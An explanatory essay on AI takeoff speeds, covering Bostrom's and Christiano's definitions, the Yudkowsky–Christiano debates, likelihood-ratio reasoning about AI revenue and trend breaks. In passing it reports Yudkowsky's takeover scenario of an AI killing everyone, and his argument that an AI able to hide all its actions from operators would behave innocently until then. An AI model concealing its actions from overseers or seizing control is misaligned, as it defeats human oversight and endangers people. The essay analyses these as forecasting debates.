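# Whether fast and slow takeoff views make different predictions before human-level AI

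## What fast and slow takeoff mean

"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers have argued for almost two decades about how that period will unfold. People who hold the fast-takeoff view expect AI to remain a technology of ordinary importance until it abruptly transforms the world. People who hold the slow-takeoff view expect AI systems that still fall short of human ability to transform the world first, so that the most powerful systems arrive when life is already changing rapidly.

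In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts the dispute. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected a leap to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain) that would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), later took up the gradualist case. Most of the later argument uses terms from his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

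Human-level AI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean this or some lower bar. Full automation is the point at which AI can do all the tasks in a stated field without people. The field must be specified because AI research might reach that point well before the whole economy does. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes progress toward AGI as AI doing a rising share of the work of building the next AI. A coding assistant does perhaps 1% of it, later systems do 5% or 50%, and an AGI could by definition do 100%, faster than people and in millions of copies. Both definitions concern what AI can do, so laws or cautious employers may keep people in a job long after AI meets them.

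### Bostrom's scale

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined fast and slow takeoff by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, summarises his definitions as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. He measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, according to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of discussions at a MIRI summer programme in 2019.

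Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, so his scale doesn't cover the years before human-level AI, when an early test of the two views would have to take place. His threshold for "slow" is also very high. A three-year takeoff would count as moderate.

### Christiano's test

Christiano thinks the two camps disagree mainly about what happens before superintelligence. He proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world's economies produce. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

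World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If output grows by 10%, 16%, 25% and 40% in four successive years and then by 100% in the fifth, it multiplies by about 2.2 in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If it grows by 3%, 3%, 10% and 30% before the 100% year, it rises by only about half in those four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though two years of extraordinary growth came first. Christiano's line therefore separates a long and very large run-up from everything shorter, and a fast takeoff can still come with some warning.

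In a passage that a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Christiano writes that "merely very powerful" AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and will be enough for something like 50% annual growth, if not 100%. He thinks the gap between the two kinds of AI will probably be years, not months or decades.

AI Impacts generalised the test and looked in estimates of past world output for times when output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The same probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though AI Impacts calls the records for that time fairly sparse. Nothing since 3000 BC qualifies, including the Industrial Revolution. This record favours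 Christiano, since a fast takeoff by his definition would be the first such case in five thousand years. But there have been few very large transitions, the data on them are very poor, and agriculture, the transition closest to a change in the basic nature of an economy, seems to be one of the two cases.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because he thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which is easier. That AI, he argues, would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the better one would. He reasons that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half that sum to train an AI that could merely transform the world, since it would bring six months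 of enormous profits. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript. Yudkowsky first objected to Christiano's description of his opponents' view, which was that in a fast takeoff growth accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expected growth never to reach 3,000%. Instead, world output would keep growing at about 5% a year (Christiano put the current figure at 3 to 4%) until a powerful AI killed everyone within seconds and turned the world to its own purposes.

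Under the test, that story clearly counts as a fast takeoff, but on a technicality. Yudkowsky is happy to say that no four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. He thinks regulation and slow adoption will hold output near its trend whatever AI can do in the laboratory, so he doubts that output tracks what matters. There is evidence on each side of that dispute. On his view, economic growth would still look normal in the last year before takeoff.

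Yudkowsky partly accepts the first step of Christiano's argument, that some earlier system will always turn out to have contained most of the ingredients. He denies that the earlier system must therefore have had most of the effect, or even a tenth of it. He asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its design and carried a tenth of its transactions. He adds a reason specific to AI. A system that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything would have reason to act. A small gain in ability could then produce a large change in behaviour.

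Christiano replied that he defines precursors by what they can do, not by the share of ideas they contain. He argued that if a prototype could bootstrap itself to overwhelming power in a day, a system that could have done it in a month would have existed years earlier and would have taken off first. The two therefore disagree about whether AI's effects grow in step with its abilities when many people are trying hard to turn those abilities into effects. Christiano thinks competition nearly guarantees that they do. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive system could be an odd prototype outside the main areas of investment, just as the Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a small part of all spending on transport.

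Christiano had summed up his own position by saying that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, *sooner*. Yudkowsky also objected to this summary, calling it disingenuous. He said that on the correct graph, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks, climbs gradually, and peaks later.

Christiano compares the fast and slow views at a given time before superintelligence, while Yudkowsky compares them at a given time from today. If superintelligence arrives in year 20 on either view, then by year 17 the slow-takeoff world has already changed enormously and the fast-takeoff world has not, so "larger impact, sooner" is right. Yudkowsky instead lets the date depend on the view. If an abrupt takeoff happens in year 10, while a gradual one begins in year 9 and finishes in year 16, then in year 11 the abrupt world is the more transformed one. Christiano's statement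 holds as a claim that large effects come before the most powerful systems, but an observer who doesn't know when superintelligence will arrive can't use it to predict what next year will bring.

### Four questions under one pair of labels

By 2020, "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" had so many meanings that Matthew Barnett compiled a catalogue of them, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. When he asked people who argued for one or the other exactly what they meant, it was often quite different from what he had assumed. Four questions account for much of the confusion: how long takeoff lasts, whether it is continuous, whether one project or the whole world goes through it, and when it starts.

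Bostrom's scale measures only how long takeoff lasts, which depends on the chosen start and end points. Suppose AI short of human level doubles world output over four years, and the first human-level system then becomes superintelligent within days. That takeoff is slow by Christiano's test and fast by Bostrom's.

Continuity is a separate matter, and it always refers to some particular measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognisable. Progress would be steady on a graph of the right quantity, yet most people would experience the change as sudden. Yudkowsky similarly says that one can always find some step in a process that was continuous on some level.

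A smooth takeoff can also be short. Christiano supposes that at some stage AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, and in the 2021 exchange he talks of doubling times that shrink from twelve months to six to three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, the whole series would fit inside 24 months. Limits on chips, electricity and the time experiments take would break the pattern at some point, but progress would still go from the first doubling to very fast in well under two years, without an abrupt jump. The blogger Raemon goes further in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time on average, because in a smooth takeoff people are already using AI's output to build more AI, whereas a sharp one implies that nobody seriously did so until near the end. He would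 replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". The older terms are still in use, and in Christiano's sense "slow" means only that the large effects come first.

A central question in the 2008 debate was whether one project or many would drive takeoff. Hanson pictured improvement spread across a whole economy, while fast-takeoff arguments often involve a single developer whose system gets so far ahead that nobody can restrain it. But people can combine either answer with different views on the other questions about takeoff. Yudkowsky, for example, said he would expect discontinuous and fatal behaviour even if AGI came from a crowded industry, with many firms adding small innovations along a route everybody could see.

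The start date, usually called "timelines", is the easiest to confuse with speed, since both are about how soon things happen. Raemon thinks people confuse them partly because Christiano, who popularised "slow takeoff", also expected AI to take longer to arrive. But a person can hold either view without the other. A post from Planned Obsolescence, a publication about AI's future, suggests that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect AGI very soon and a very long takeoff after it. Such a person might agree with Yudkowsky about the year AGI is first announced but disagree with him about almost everything after that.

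### Why the answer matters

The main practical difference is how much warning people get. If weaker systems transform the world first, Alexander notes, researchers can test AI that is slightly below human level and governments will have visible reasons to act, though the outcome will then depend on messy competition among companies and states. If the change is abrupt, conventional opinion may still place it decades away when it happens, and methods for controlling such a system must be ready beforehand, without trial and error on anything similar. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff reasonably safe for similar reasons. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which presents a case in the spirit of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so starting sooner could be worthwhile in exchange for a longer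 transition. This reasoning depends on the transition actually being long. A smooth takeoff that took eighteen months, largely inside a few companies, would give a legislature hardly more time than an abrupt one.

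## When two views make different predictions

To test the fast and slow views before human-level AI, people need a distinguishing sign, which is an observation that is clearly more probable on one view than on the other. The likelihood ratio measures the sign's strength. It is the probability of the observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If the ratio is 1, the observation favors neither view. The further the ratio is from 1, the more a person should change their mind.

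The ratio multiplies a person's odds. Someone who thinks a slow takeoff is three times as likely as a fast one has odds of 3 to 1, or 75% confidence in a slow takeoff. If they see something twice as probable on the fast view, their odds fall to 3 to 2 and their confidence to 60%. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 would fall only from 99.9% to 99.8% on the same evidence.

A likelihood ratio needs a probability from each side, which caused trouble when Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on in late 2021. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano publish his own forecasts for the next five years and take the credit if they came true. Christiano replied that his view amounted to "crazy stuff happens rarely", so if 2 out of 20 crazy things happened, he still couldn't tell whether to pay more attention to Yudkowsky, who hadn't said how many he expected.

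### A batch of small bets

Christiano wanted to work with Yudkowsky to find several events they disagreed about modestly, and to count the results together. In his example, he gives each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%.

If none of the eight events happens, the likelihood ratio in Christiano's favour is (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about 2. If exactly one happens, the ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is 3 × (0.88/0.96)⁷, or about 1.6. The factor of 3 is there because Yudkowsky thought the event that happened was three times as likely as Christiano did, and the seven that didn't happen each count slightly against Yudkowsky.

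| Events that happen | Probability if each has a 4% chance | Probability if each has a 12% chance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 for Christiano |
| Exactly one | 24% | 39% | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
| Two or more | 4% | 25% | 6.5 for Yudkowsky |

Even if Yudkowsky's numbers are right, there is a 36% chance that none of the eight events happens and the result counts against him, so one batch can't settle much. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. If all eight depended on the same breakthrough and would happen together or not at all, seeing none of them would count against him by a factor of only 0.96/0.88, or about 1.09. The events in AI forecasts often share causes, so the factor for a real batch of eight would probably be between 1.09 and 2.

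Larger disagreements would be more informative, but they are hard to find. Yudkowsky said he expected it to be very hard to find anything that he would give a 75% chance of happening within five years and Christiano would give 25%.

People also disagree about whether a factor of two in the evidence matters much. In a 2023 discussion, a commenter defending Yudkowsky put the evidence so far at about a factor of four, and said Yudkowsky could accept all of it and still hold fast takeoff as his leading hypothesis. Christiano answered that a factor of two is about as much as people normally get when they compare realistic views of a messy subject. He argued that nobody can ignore a couple of these factors every few years, since ten of them take a person from 99.9% confidence to 50%. He complained that he didn't know at what point people with Yudkowsky's view would start to change their minds.

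### Why evidence can seem to leave a view untouched

Both sides expect ordinary economic growth for now, and Yudkowsky expects it right up to the end. A further reason he gives in Yudkowsky and Christiano is that some processes return to their trend even after a discontinuity, and world output is one of these until an AI can leave the trend altogether. Another year of 3% growth therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1, and neither side should update on it. But if output grew by 3% in a year when AI was already doing much of the world's work, that would surprise Christiano and not Yudkowsky, so it would favour Yudkowsky's view.

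A theory can also have no bearing on the question. The law of conservation of energy doesn't imply any particular half-life for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Physicists work out the half-life from other knowledge, and the law is equally well supported whatever the answer is, because people who doubted the law would have no special opinion about tritium either. But if a rival theory, incompatible with the law, implied a half-life of almost exactly the measured value, the measurement would support the rival and weaken the case for the law, even though the law implied nothing about tritium.

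Finally, a person may spread their probability over many outcomes. In Christiano's example, Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, while Bob thinks it is equally likely to end at any moment between 0 and 1. If the world still exists at time 0.5, the evidence favours Alice by 2 to 1, because she was certain it would and Bob gave it only a 50% chance. At time 0.9 the ratio is 10 to 1. Bob's view becomes steadily less likely for as long as the world survives, and only the world ending before time 1 could reverse this. Christiano accepted that this looks unfair to Bob, but thought it followed from what Bob believes.

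The fast view is like Bob's in this way. Evidence against it can build up over years, while much of the evidence for it would appear during the takeoff, when it would be too late to prepare.

### Byrnes and Christiano on AI revenue

In the 2023 discussion, Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by how much AI earns before it is powerful enough to double world output in a year. On the slow view, general AI systems bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year by then, and automating the whole economy looks like the next step in a trend. On the fast view, they bring in less. He guessed at a range from $10 million ("ten people in a basement") to $10 trillion. He thought spending might be a steadier measure than revenue, because revenue depends on accounting details such as which transactions happen inside one firm.

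He then supposed that someone with the fast view spreads their probability evenly over the six tenfold steps in that range. He guessed that large, general deep learning systems (neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data) would earn about $1 billion in 2023. That is two of the six steps, so the fast view had given AI a two-thirds chance of getting that far, while the slow view had practically required it. This evidence favors the slow view by 3 to 2, and reaching $100 billion would favor it by 3 to 1. Christiano was frustrated that people who expected a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, didn't acknowledge this as evidence.

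Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, objected to the method. He expected a fast takeoff, meaning less than two years from when people widely know how AGI algorithms can work to explosive change. But he didn't think that large language models (LLMs), the systems earning the money, were an early form of AGI. In his view, Christiano was therefore asking how much a certain kind of ordinary software would earn, and treating an even spread as the fast view's answer when that view doesn't imply one. Byrnes, who came up with the tritium example, said his belief in fast takeoff constrained his forecast of AI revenue no more than his belief in plate tectonics did. To forecast revenue, he would look at what the systems can do and how big the relevant markets are.

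Christiano replied that a claim about AGI alone might have no bearing on revenue, but a claim about takeoff speed does. If systems short of AGI transform the world first, then the takeoff is slow, whatever AGI turns out to be like. So anyone who expects a fast takeoff also believes that these earlier systems won't transform the world, and that belief must start to look wrong at some level of AI revenue. He allowed that Byrnes might consider only one stretch of revenue growth unlikely, for example from $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, in which case Byrnes would update only as revenue grew through that range.

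Byrnes first described a ceiling without giving a figure. He said systems short of AGI might eventually matter as much as the internet, the car or the printing press and then level off, which would be an enormous effect by everyday standards but wouldn't change how people should think about AGI. Christiano asked for a probability distribution over where the levelling off happens. He also asked whether seeing language models at $10 billion or $100 billion was no evidence, and what principle makes $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible. Byrnes put the internet's effect above $10 trillion. Christiano doubted that figure but offered to extend the range to $100 trillion, since on his usual definition a fast takeoff remains technically possible until about that point.

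How much we can learn from revenue depends heavily on the answer to Christiano's question. The table gives the likelihood ratio for the slow view over the fast one. I assume that the slow view makes each level practically certain and that the fast view spreads its probability evenly over the tenfold steps in the range shown.

| Annual AI revenue reached | Ceiling between $10 million and $10 trillion | Ceiling between $10 million and $100 trillion | Ceiling between $1 trillion and $100 trillion |
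|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| $10 trillion | fast view ruled out | 7 | 2 |

OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so OpenAI has already passed the $10 billion row. For someone whose ceiling lies in the last column's range, this is not evidence.

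### Whether the lower levels were obvious

Byrnes argued that the last column is the reasonable one, at least at the low end. Language translation was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using a poor free translation program in the 1990s, so he thought it would be very unreasonable to predict that AI short of AGI would never pass $1 billion a year. Christiano's theory made the obvious prediction that AI would pass $1 billion and the controversial prediction that it would pass $100 trillion before any abrupt takeoff. Byrnes argued that confirming the obvious one tells people almost nothing. The arithmetic supports him, because if the fast view had given a 99% chance to passing $1 billion, the likelihood ratio when it happened was about 1.01.

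Christiano said nobody could have been sure in advance that training a network to imitate human text would let it hold customer-support conversations, write marketing copy or help software engineers. He treated revenue of $1 billion a year as a rough indicator of how general the systems had become. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what language models could do should revise their views, but he didn't see what the revenue figure added. He thought it was tiny beside an information technology industry of more than $1 trillion, and he was mostly surprised that it was so low.

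Byrnes admitted he was guessing what people used to find obvious, without checking what they said at the time. This is a serious weakness in his argument. A likelihood ratio is equally valid whether the observation came before or after the theory, provided the probabilities are assigned honestly. But once people know what happened, they tend to think their theory made it likely.

Ngo and Yudkowsky, the transcript of a conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, contains an argument about the same difficulty. Yudkowsky's case about AGI relied heavily on expected utility theory, which describes how an agent weighs outcomes by their value and probability. Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made. Yudkowsky said that most of its predictions are things people already knew, such as that people want some things more than others. He compared it to evolutionary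 psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. Nobody is impressed by that prediction because it is common sense, he said, but a theory that gave minds some other origin would not have made it. Ngo replied that very clever people have badly misjudged how well a beautiful theory fits data they had already seen, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this mistake.

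Both points apply to AI revenue. Byrnes may be right that a sensible person with his view would always have expected AI to earn billions. But Christiano couldn't know this without a forecast written beforehand. He said that if people don't state predictions, he will update on his own understanding of what their view implies.

Christiano also said that he had gone from 25% to 50% on the claim that scaling up deep learning "is the real deal" and leads to transformation soon. He thought the fast growth in revenue and investment was almost certain to appear if large deep learning systems were going to transform the world, and had perhaps a 25% chance of appearing otherwise. His odds rose by a factor of three, slightly less than the factor of about four that these estimates implied, which would have taken him to 57%. The claim is about whether and when deep learning transforms the world, so a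 person could accept the whole update and still expect the transformation to come abruptly.

### If the fast view rests on short timelines

Christiano recognised one realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems. Someone might think, for reasons of their own, that AGI will arrive so soon that earlier systems won't have time to transform the world.

Suppose AI revenue starts at $1 billion and triples every year, reaching $10 trillion in a little over eight years. Someone who expects AGI in three years then expects a fast takeoff and revenue of about $27 billion when AGI arrives, without believing that revenue has a ceiling. Christiano's first premise is true of this person, who thinks earlier systems won't transform the world before AGI. But it doesn't follow that this person expects a limit on what those systems could earn. Revenue passing $10 billion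 is then no evidence against the fast view, because this person expected it as confidently as Christiano did.

The evidence is instead the passage of time, since each year without AGI counts against someone who expected it soon, just as each moment counts against Bob. Another participant in the discussion read Christiano's whole argument this way: Yudkowsky thought AGI might have happened by now, Christiano didn't, and it hasn't. On that reading, the same evidence also supports the view that AGI is impossible. Christiano was not sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about dates, and said that in 2010 he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2023 at about 5%. He thought they disagreed about how much weak AI systems can do. The revenue argument works only if he is right about this.

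Byrnes's view doesn't depend on short timelines. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he puts AGI probably 5 to 25 years away, which at anything like recent growth rates would give language models time to transform the economy if they were able to. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI and to appear in a world "not wildly different from today's", which he explicitly contrasts with Christiano's four-year doubling. His view therefore requires a ceiling on what language models can achieve, and Christiano can fairly ask where it lies. Byrnes is entitled to put it high, but then revenue becomes strong evidence only when it reaches the trillions, and by that time AI will already be changing the economy substantially.

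Christiano had also asked for a description of the tasks that language models won't be able to do, and Byrnes's essay gives one. Byrnes writes that today's systems are nowhere near being able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help, and he expects that language models never will be. This is a much better test of his view than revenue. A language model succeeding would be very strong evidence against his view, while continued failure would be much weaker evidence for it, because people who expect a slow takeoff also expect language models to fail at this for some time.

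## The claim that both sides expect the same until late

In late 2021, Yudkowsky explained why he and Christiano had found so little to bet on. He wrote that his own story looks like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while Christiano's looks like smooth growth until it ends the world smoothly. He added that both of them know how good forecasters work, so both predict the next few years by extending straight lines for as long as they can. Alexander agreed in Astral Codex Ten, writing that everything grows at a steady rate on both views and that the two worlds "look the same until you are dead".

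If both sides expect the same until late, people can't find out which view is correct until the knowledge no longer helps them. But the claim depends on three demanding conditions. Both sides must give nearly the same probabilities to near-term events, including unusual ones. Whatever causes the abrupt change must not show up earlier in anything people measure. And the large effects that Christiano expects must come so late that seeing them is of little use.

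### How often trends break

Christiano accepted that he and Yudkowsky might agree about everything until AGI, but thought it unlikely. Anyone who extends a trend has an opinion, perhaps unstated, about how often trends break. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky expected breaks too often and didn't know in which fields they would be surprising, and he offered to bet on both points.

He offered other subjects too. He expected almost all AI profits to come from areas that had been nearly as profitable in recent years, and he expected spending on AI to keep growing. He thought Yudkowsky overrated the lead of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and expected AGI too soon. He thought they disagreed because Yudkowsky read too many papers and press releases, which make progress look more sudden than it does to the people doing the work.

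Christiano also argued that Yudkowsky's position implies many predictions. If every surprise has some smooth measure behind it that nobody could have picked beforehand, then many of the measures people do pick beforehand must turn out to jump. For any measure picked beforehand, a gradualist should give a higher probability of smoothness than Yudkowsky does, so the two can bet on it.

Yudkowsky answered that he doesn't know which trends will break. Where Christiano expects a trend to continue, Yudkowsky said he would shrug and say it might continue or break. He also doubted that the smooth graphs track anything he cares about. He compared them to a smooth million-year trend in brain size, which people couldn't use to predict when humans would land on the Moon.

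Christiano called the claim that both sides expect the same until late "totally bogus". He was willing to predict the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its scores on any current benchmark. He said Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones.

Christiano is right that the two positions differ. He makes a narrow forecast that a trend will continue, while someone who says it might continue or break makes a wide one. The forecasts look the same only if nobody attaches numbers to them. Over many trends, the narrow forecaster will do better if trends nearly always continue, and the wide one will do better if breaks are common.

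AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by how many years of normal progress arrived at once, and found ten that were large and well supported. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, so they warned against treating this result as a base rate. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a base rate and arrived at 24%.

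Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. People have worked on AI for about sixty years, so they may already have made the easy gains. He also saw nothing in AI that corresponds to the new physics behind nuclear weapons. A jump around human level is also a much more specific event than a jump somewhere along the way.

Many of the jumps AI Impacts found were also in a single feature of a technology and had little effect on its overall value. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun sent shells about six times higher than any earlier man-made object, but it was not much of a military success. Christiano can cite such cases as evidence that jumps are rare in the things people pay for. They are only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expects a jump in abilities and thinks its economic effects will come too late to matter.

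### AlphaGo and who can claim it

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that it persuades the kind of reader whom AlphaGo and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took by surprise. Christiano replied that AlphaGo had not surprised him much and that GPT-3 was far closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's.

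Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky is the transcript of a follow-up conversation, about a week after the first, that also included the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In it, Christiano tried to measure how large a jump AlphaGo was. Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap between players) a year from 1980 to 2015. By that measure, he put AlphaZero, a stronger successor to AlphaGo, five or six years ahead of schedule.

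He then redid the calculation with Elo ratings, which measure players' strength from their results against one another. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Some of the gain came from more powerful hardware, and programs that learn by playing themselves tend to get inflated ratings. His final guess was that AlphaZero was ten years ahead, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5".

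Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure in hindsight to make the jump look small. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

Christiano's estimate therefore supports Yudkowsky's description of the event. AlphaGo broke a previously plotted trend by about a decade. Christiano attributed the break to how few people had worked on Go and to a large, well-funded team replacing individual programmers. He expects big jumps in neglected fields and small ones in crowded fields, and he expects AGI to come from an extremely crowded field. This theory is reasonable, but it makes AlphaGo weak evidence about AGI for either side until they agree on whether AGI will come from a crowded field.

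Christiano's main complaint was that if he and Yudkowsky expect the same things until the end, Yudkowsky shouldn't point to the world five years later and say that it looks the way he predicted. Christiano was fine with their real disagreement having no testable consequences, but he said that in that case Yudkowsky couldn't claim that his own worldview had made great predictions or that the opposing one had made bad ones.

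Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly meant Hanson, whose published arguments did seem to him to make AlphaGo surprising. He also thought it wasn't enough for Christiano to say afterwards that he had not been surprised, and that credit should go to people who made their predictions beforehand. His examples were Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who predicted that he could master Go, and Dario Amodei, who predicted that making language models larger would keep working. By the same rule, Yudkowsky would have needed to publish a forecast about Go to claim credit for predicting AlphaGo. He could claim only that AlphaGo was evidence against another person's written views.

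A bystander objected that none of this is a track record, because people can interpret such statements in too many ways once they know the outcome. A reply fairly pointed out that, to be consistent, critics who reject Yudkowsky's vague successes for this reason should not count his vague failures against him.

Christiano also argued more generally that his view of AGI comes from beliefs about how technologies develop, how investors behave and how quickly products improve. Those beliefs also bear on ordinary forecasts, so he expected to do better than Yudkowsky on them and risked embarrassment if he didn't. He thought there was an important asymmetry if Yudkowsky's view of AGI had no connection with any near-term question. One participant who shared much of Yudkowsky's view accepted the asymmetry but still thought Yudkowsky was right.

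That position is consistent, because a theory can be true without making predictions about every question. Conservation of energy, for example, implies nothing about tritium. But other people then can't rely on Yudkowsky's forecasting record, so they have to judge his reasons for expecting an abrupt takeoff directly.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, Christiano predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would be unable to keep charging about ten times what its chips cost to make, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies that stood to gain from AI. He suggested comparing it with the chip manufacturer TSMC. Yudkowsky had no prediction of his own, so Christiano told him that he couldn't later claim that events had proved him right.

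Christiano and Yudkowsky never settled on a time span. Nvidia's shares rose several times as much as TSMC's over the following four years, which counts against Christiano's judgement about the chip business over that period. It doesn't support Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, because he had not bet on the other side.

### Where an abrupt change might show early

Christiano thought that if an abrupt takeoff were possible, similar jumps should happen on a smaller scale. If a prototype can go from useless to world-ending, then some prototypes should go from useless to earning $100 billion a year. He saw no examples of this. He said he would be surprised if $1 billion of research suddenly produced $100 billion a year, and he found it much stranger to imagine $100 million of research taking over the world.

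Yudkowsky thought that regulation would keep the jump from showing up in AI's earnings, as he thinks it will for world output. A vaccine that takes a day to design takes years to get approved for sale. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would not have approved the car until a few years after the world ended.

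Christiano said his main update from the conversation was that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money, even if someone could do so with a model that ended the world. This removed many of the easiest tests, because money was the only general way Christiano knew to measure whether something was a big deal.

Some differences between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's near-term predictions remained. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on some product's income jumping, he would choose a lightly regulated one, such as romantic chatbots or Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Christiano expected Codex to ramp up quickly to somewhat less than $10 million a year and then double in value every year. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its annual growth would be closer to twofold than tenfold. He would have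 been fairly surprised if romantic chatbots passed $1 billion a year before self-driving cars passed $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would probably reach their threshold first.

So the two did disagree about ordinary products, but they had trouble turning the disagreement into a bet because Yudkowsky's forecasts were so wide. They gave him little reason to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against a specific forecast from Christiano. Christiano declined a bet in that form, since a product failing to make money would surprise him no more than it would Yudkowsky. Only large jumps in value would count in Yudkowsky's favor, and even those seemed hard to judge fairly. Programmers might adopt a suddenly better tool slowly, and competition might keep its makers'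 income well below its value to users.

Researchers plot how a model's errors fall as they make it larger. Christiano also asked whether those curves would look distinctive as a system approached what Yudkowsky calls the "real core of generality", the ability that let human brains shaped by making stone tools later design nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive system might show no big jump on existing tasks, and might instead improve much faster on tasks that few people were yet testing.

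Given this answer, the most obvious laboratory test would not count against his view. The answer also suggests that researchers could test new systems on unusual tasks and watch for sudden gains, but neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano developed this into a forecast. Yudkowsky expects a sharp end because of thresholds like this one, or like the point at which a nuclear chain reaction becomes self-sustaining. Christiano thought these models were "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on them, but he conceded that they didn't seem to lead to many different predictions in advance.

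### What the search for bets produced

The clearest disagreement was about the scale of the AI industry. In 2021, Christiano put research and development spending at about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion a year for computer hardware. He expected something more like trillions before the end, with AI revenue probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He could imagine exceptions, such as chatbots persuading hundreds of millions of people to hand over much of their income, but he didn't expect them.

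This sign would distinguish the two views, and it could appear before human-level AI, though perhaps not long before. When Yudkowsky asked for something earlier, Christiano said he didn't know what Yudkowsky's view ruled out, because it predicted crazy events at the end and none beforehand. He asked whether it would be surprising if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years without any crazy AGI. Yudkowsky said it would be mildly surprising. He could picture self-driving cars, a much better Codex, and romantic chatbots as a hundred-billion-dollar industry and the subject of a moral panic.

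Christiano and Yudkowsky also each named one sign that would favour his own view. Christiano's was world output growing by 10% in a year before the end, which Yudkowsky thought would be hard to achieve. Yudkowsky's was early AI success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, which he thought at least four times as likely as Christiano did. Yudkowsky called the two signs a "pretty bare portfolio", though a start in both directions.

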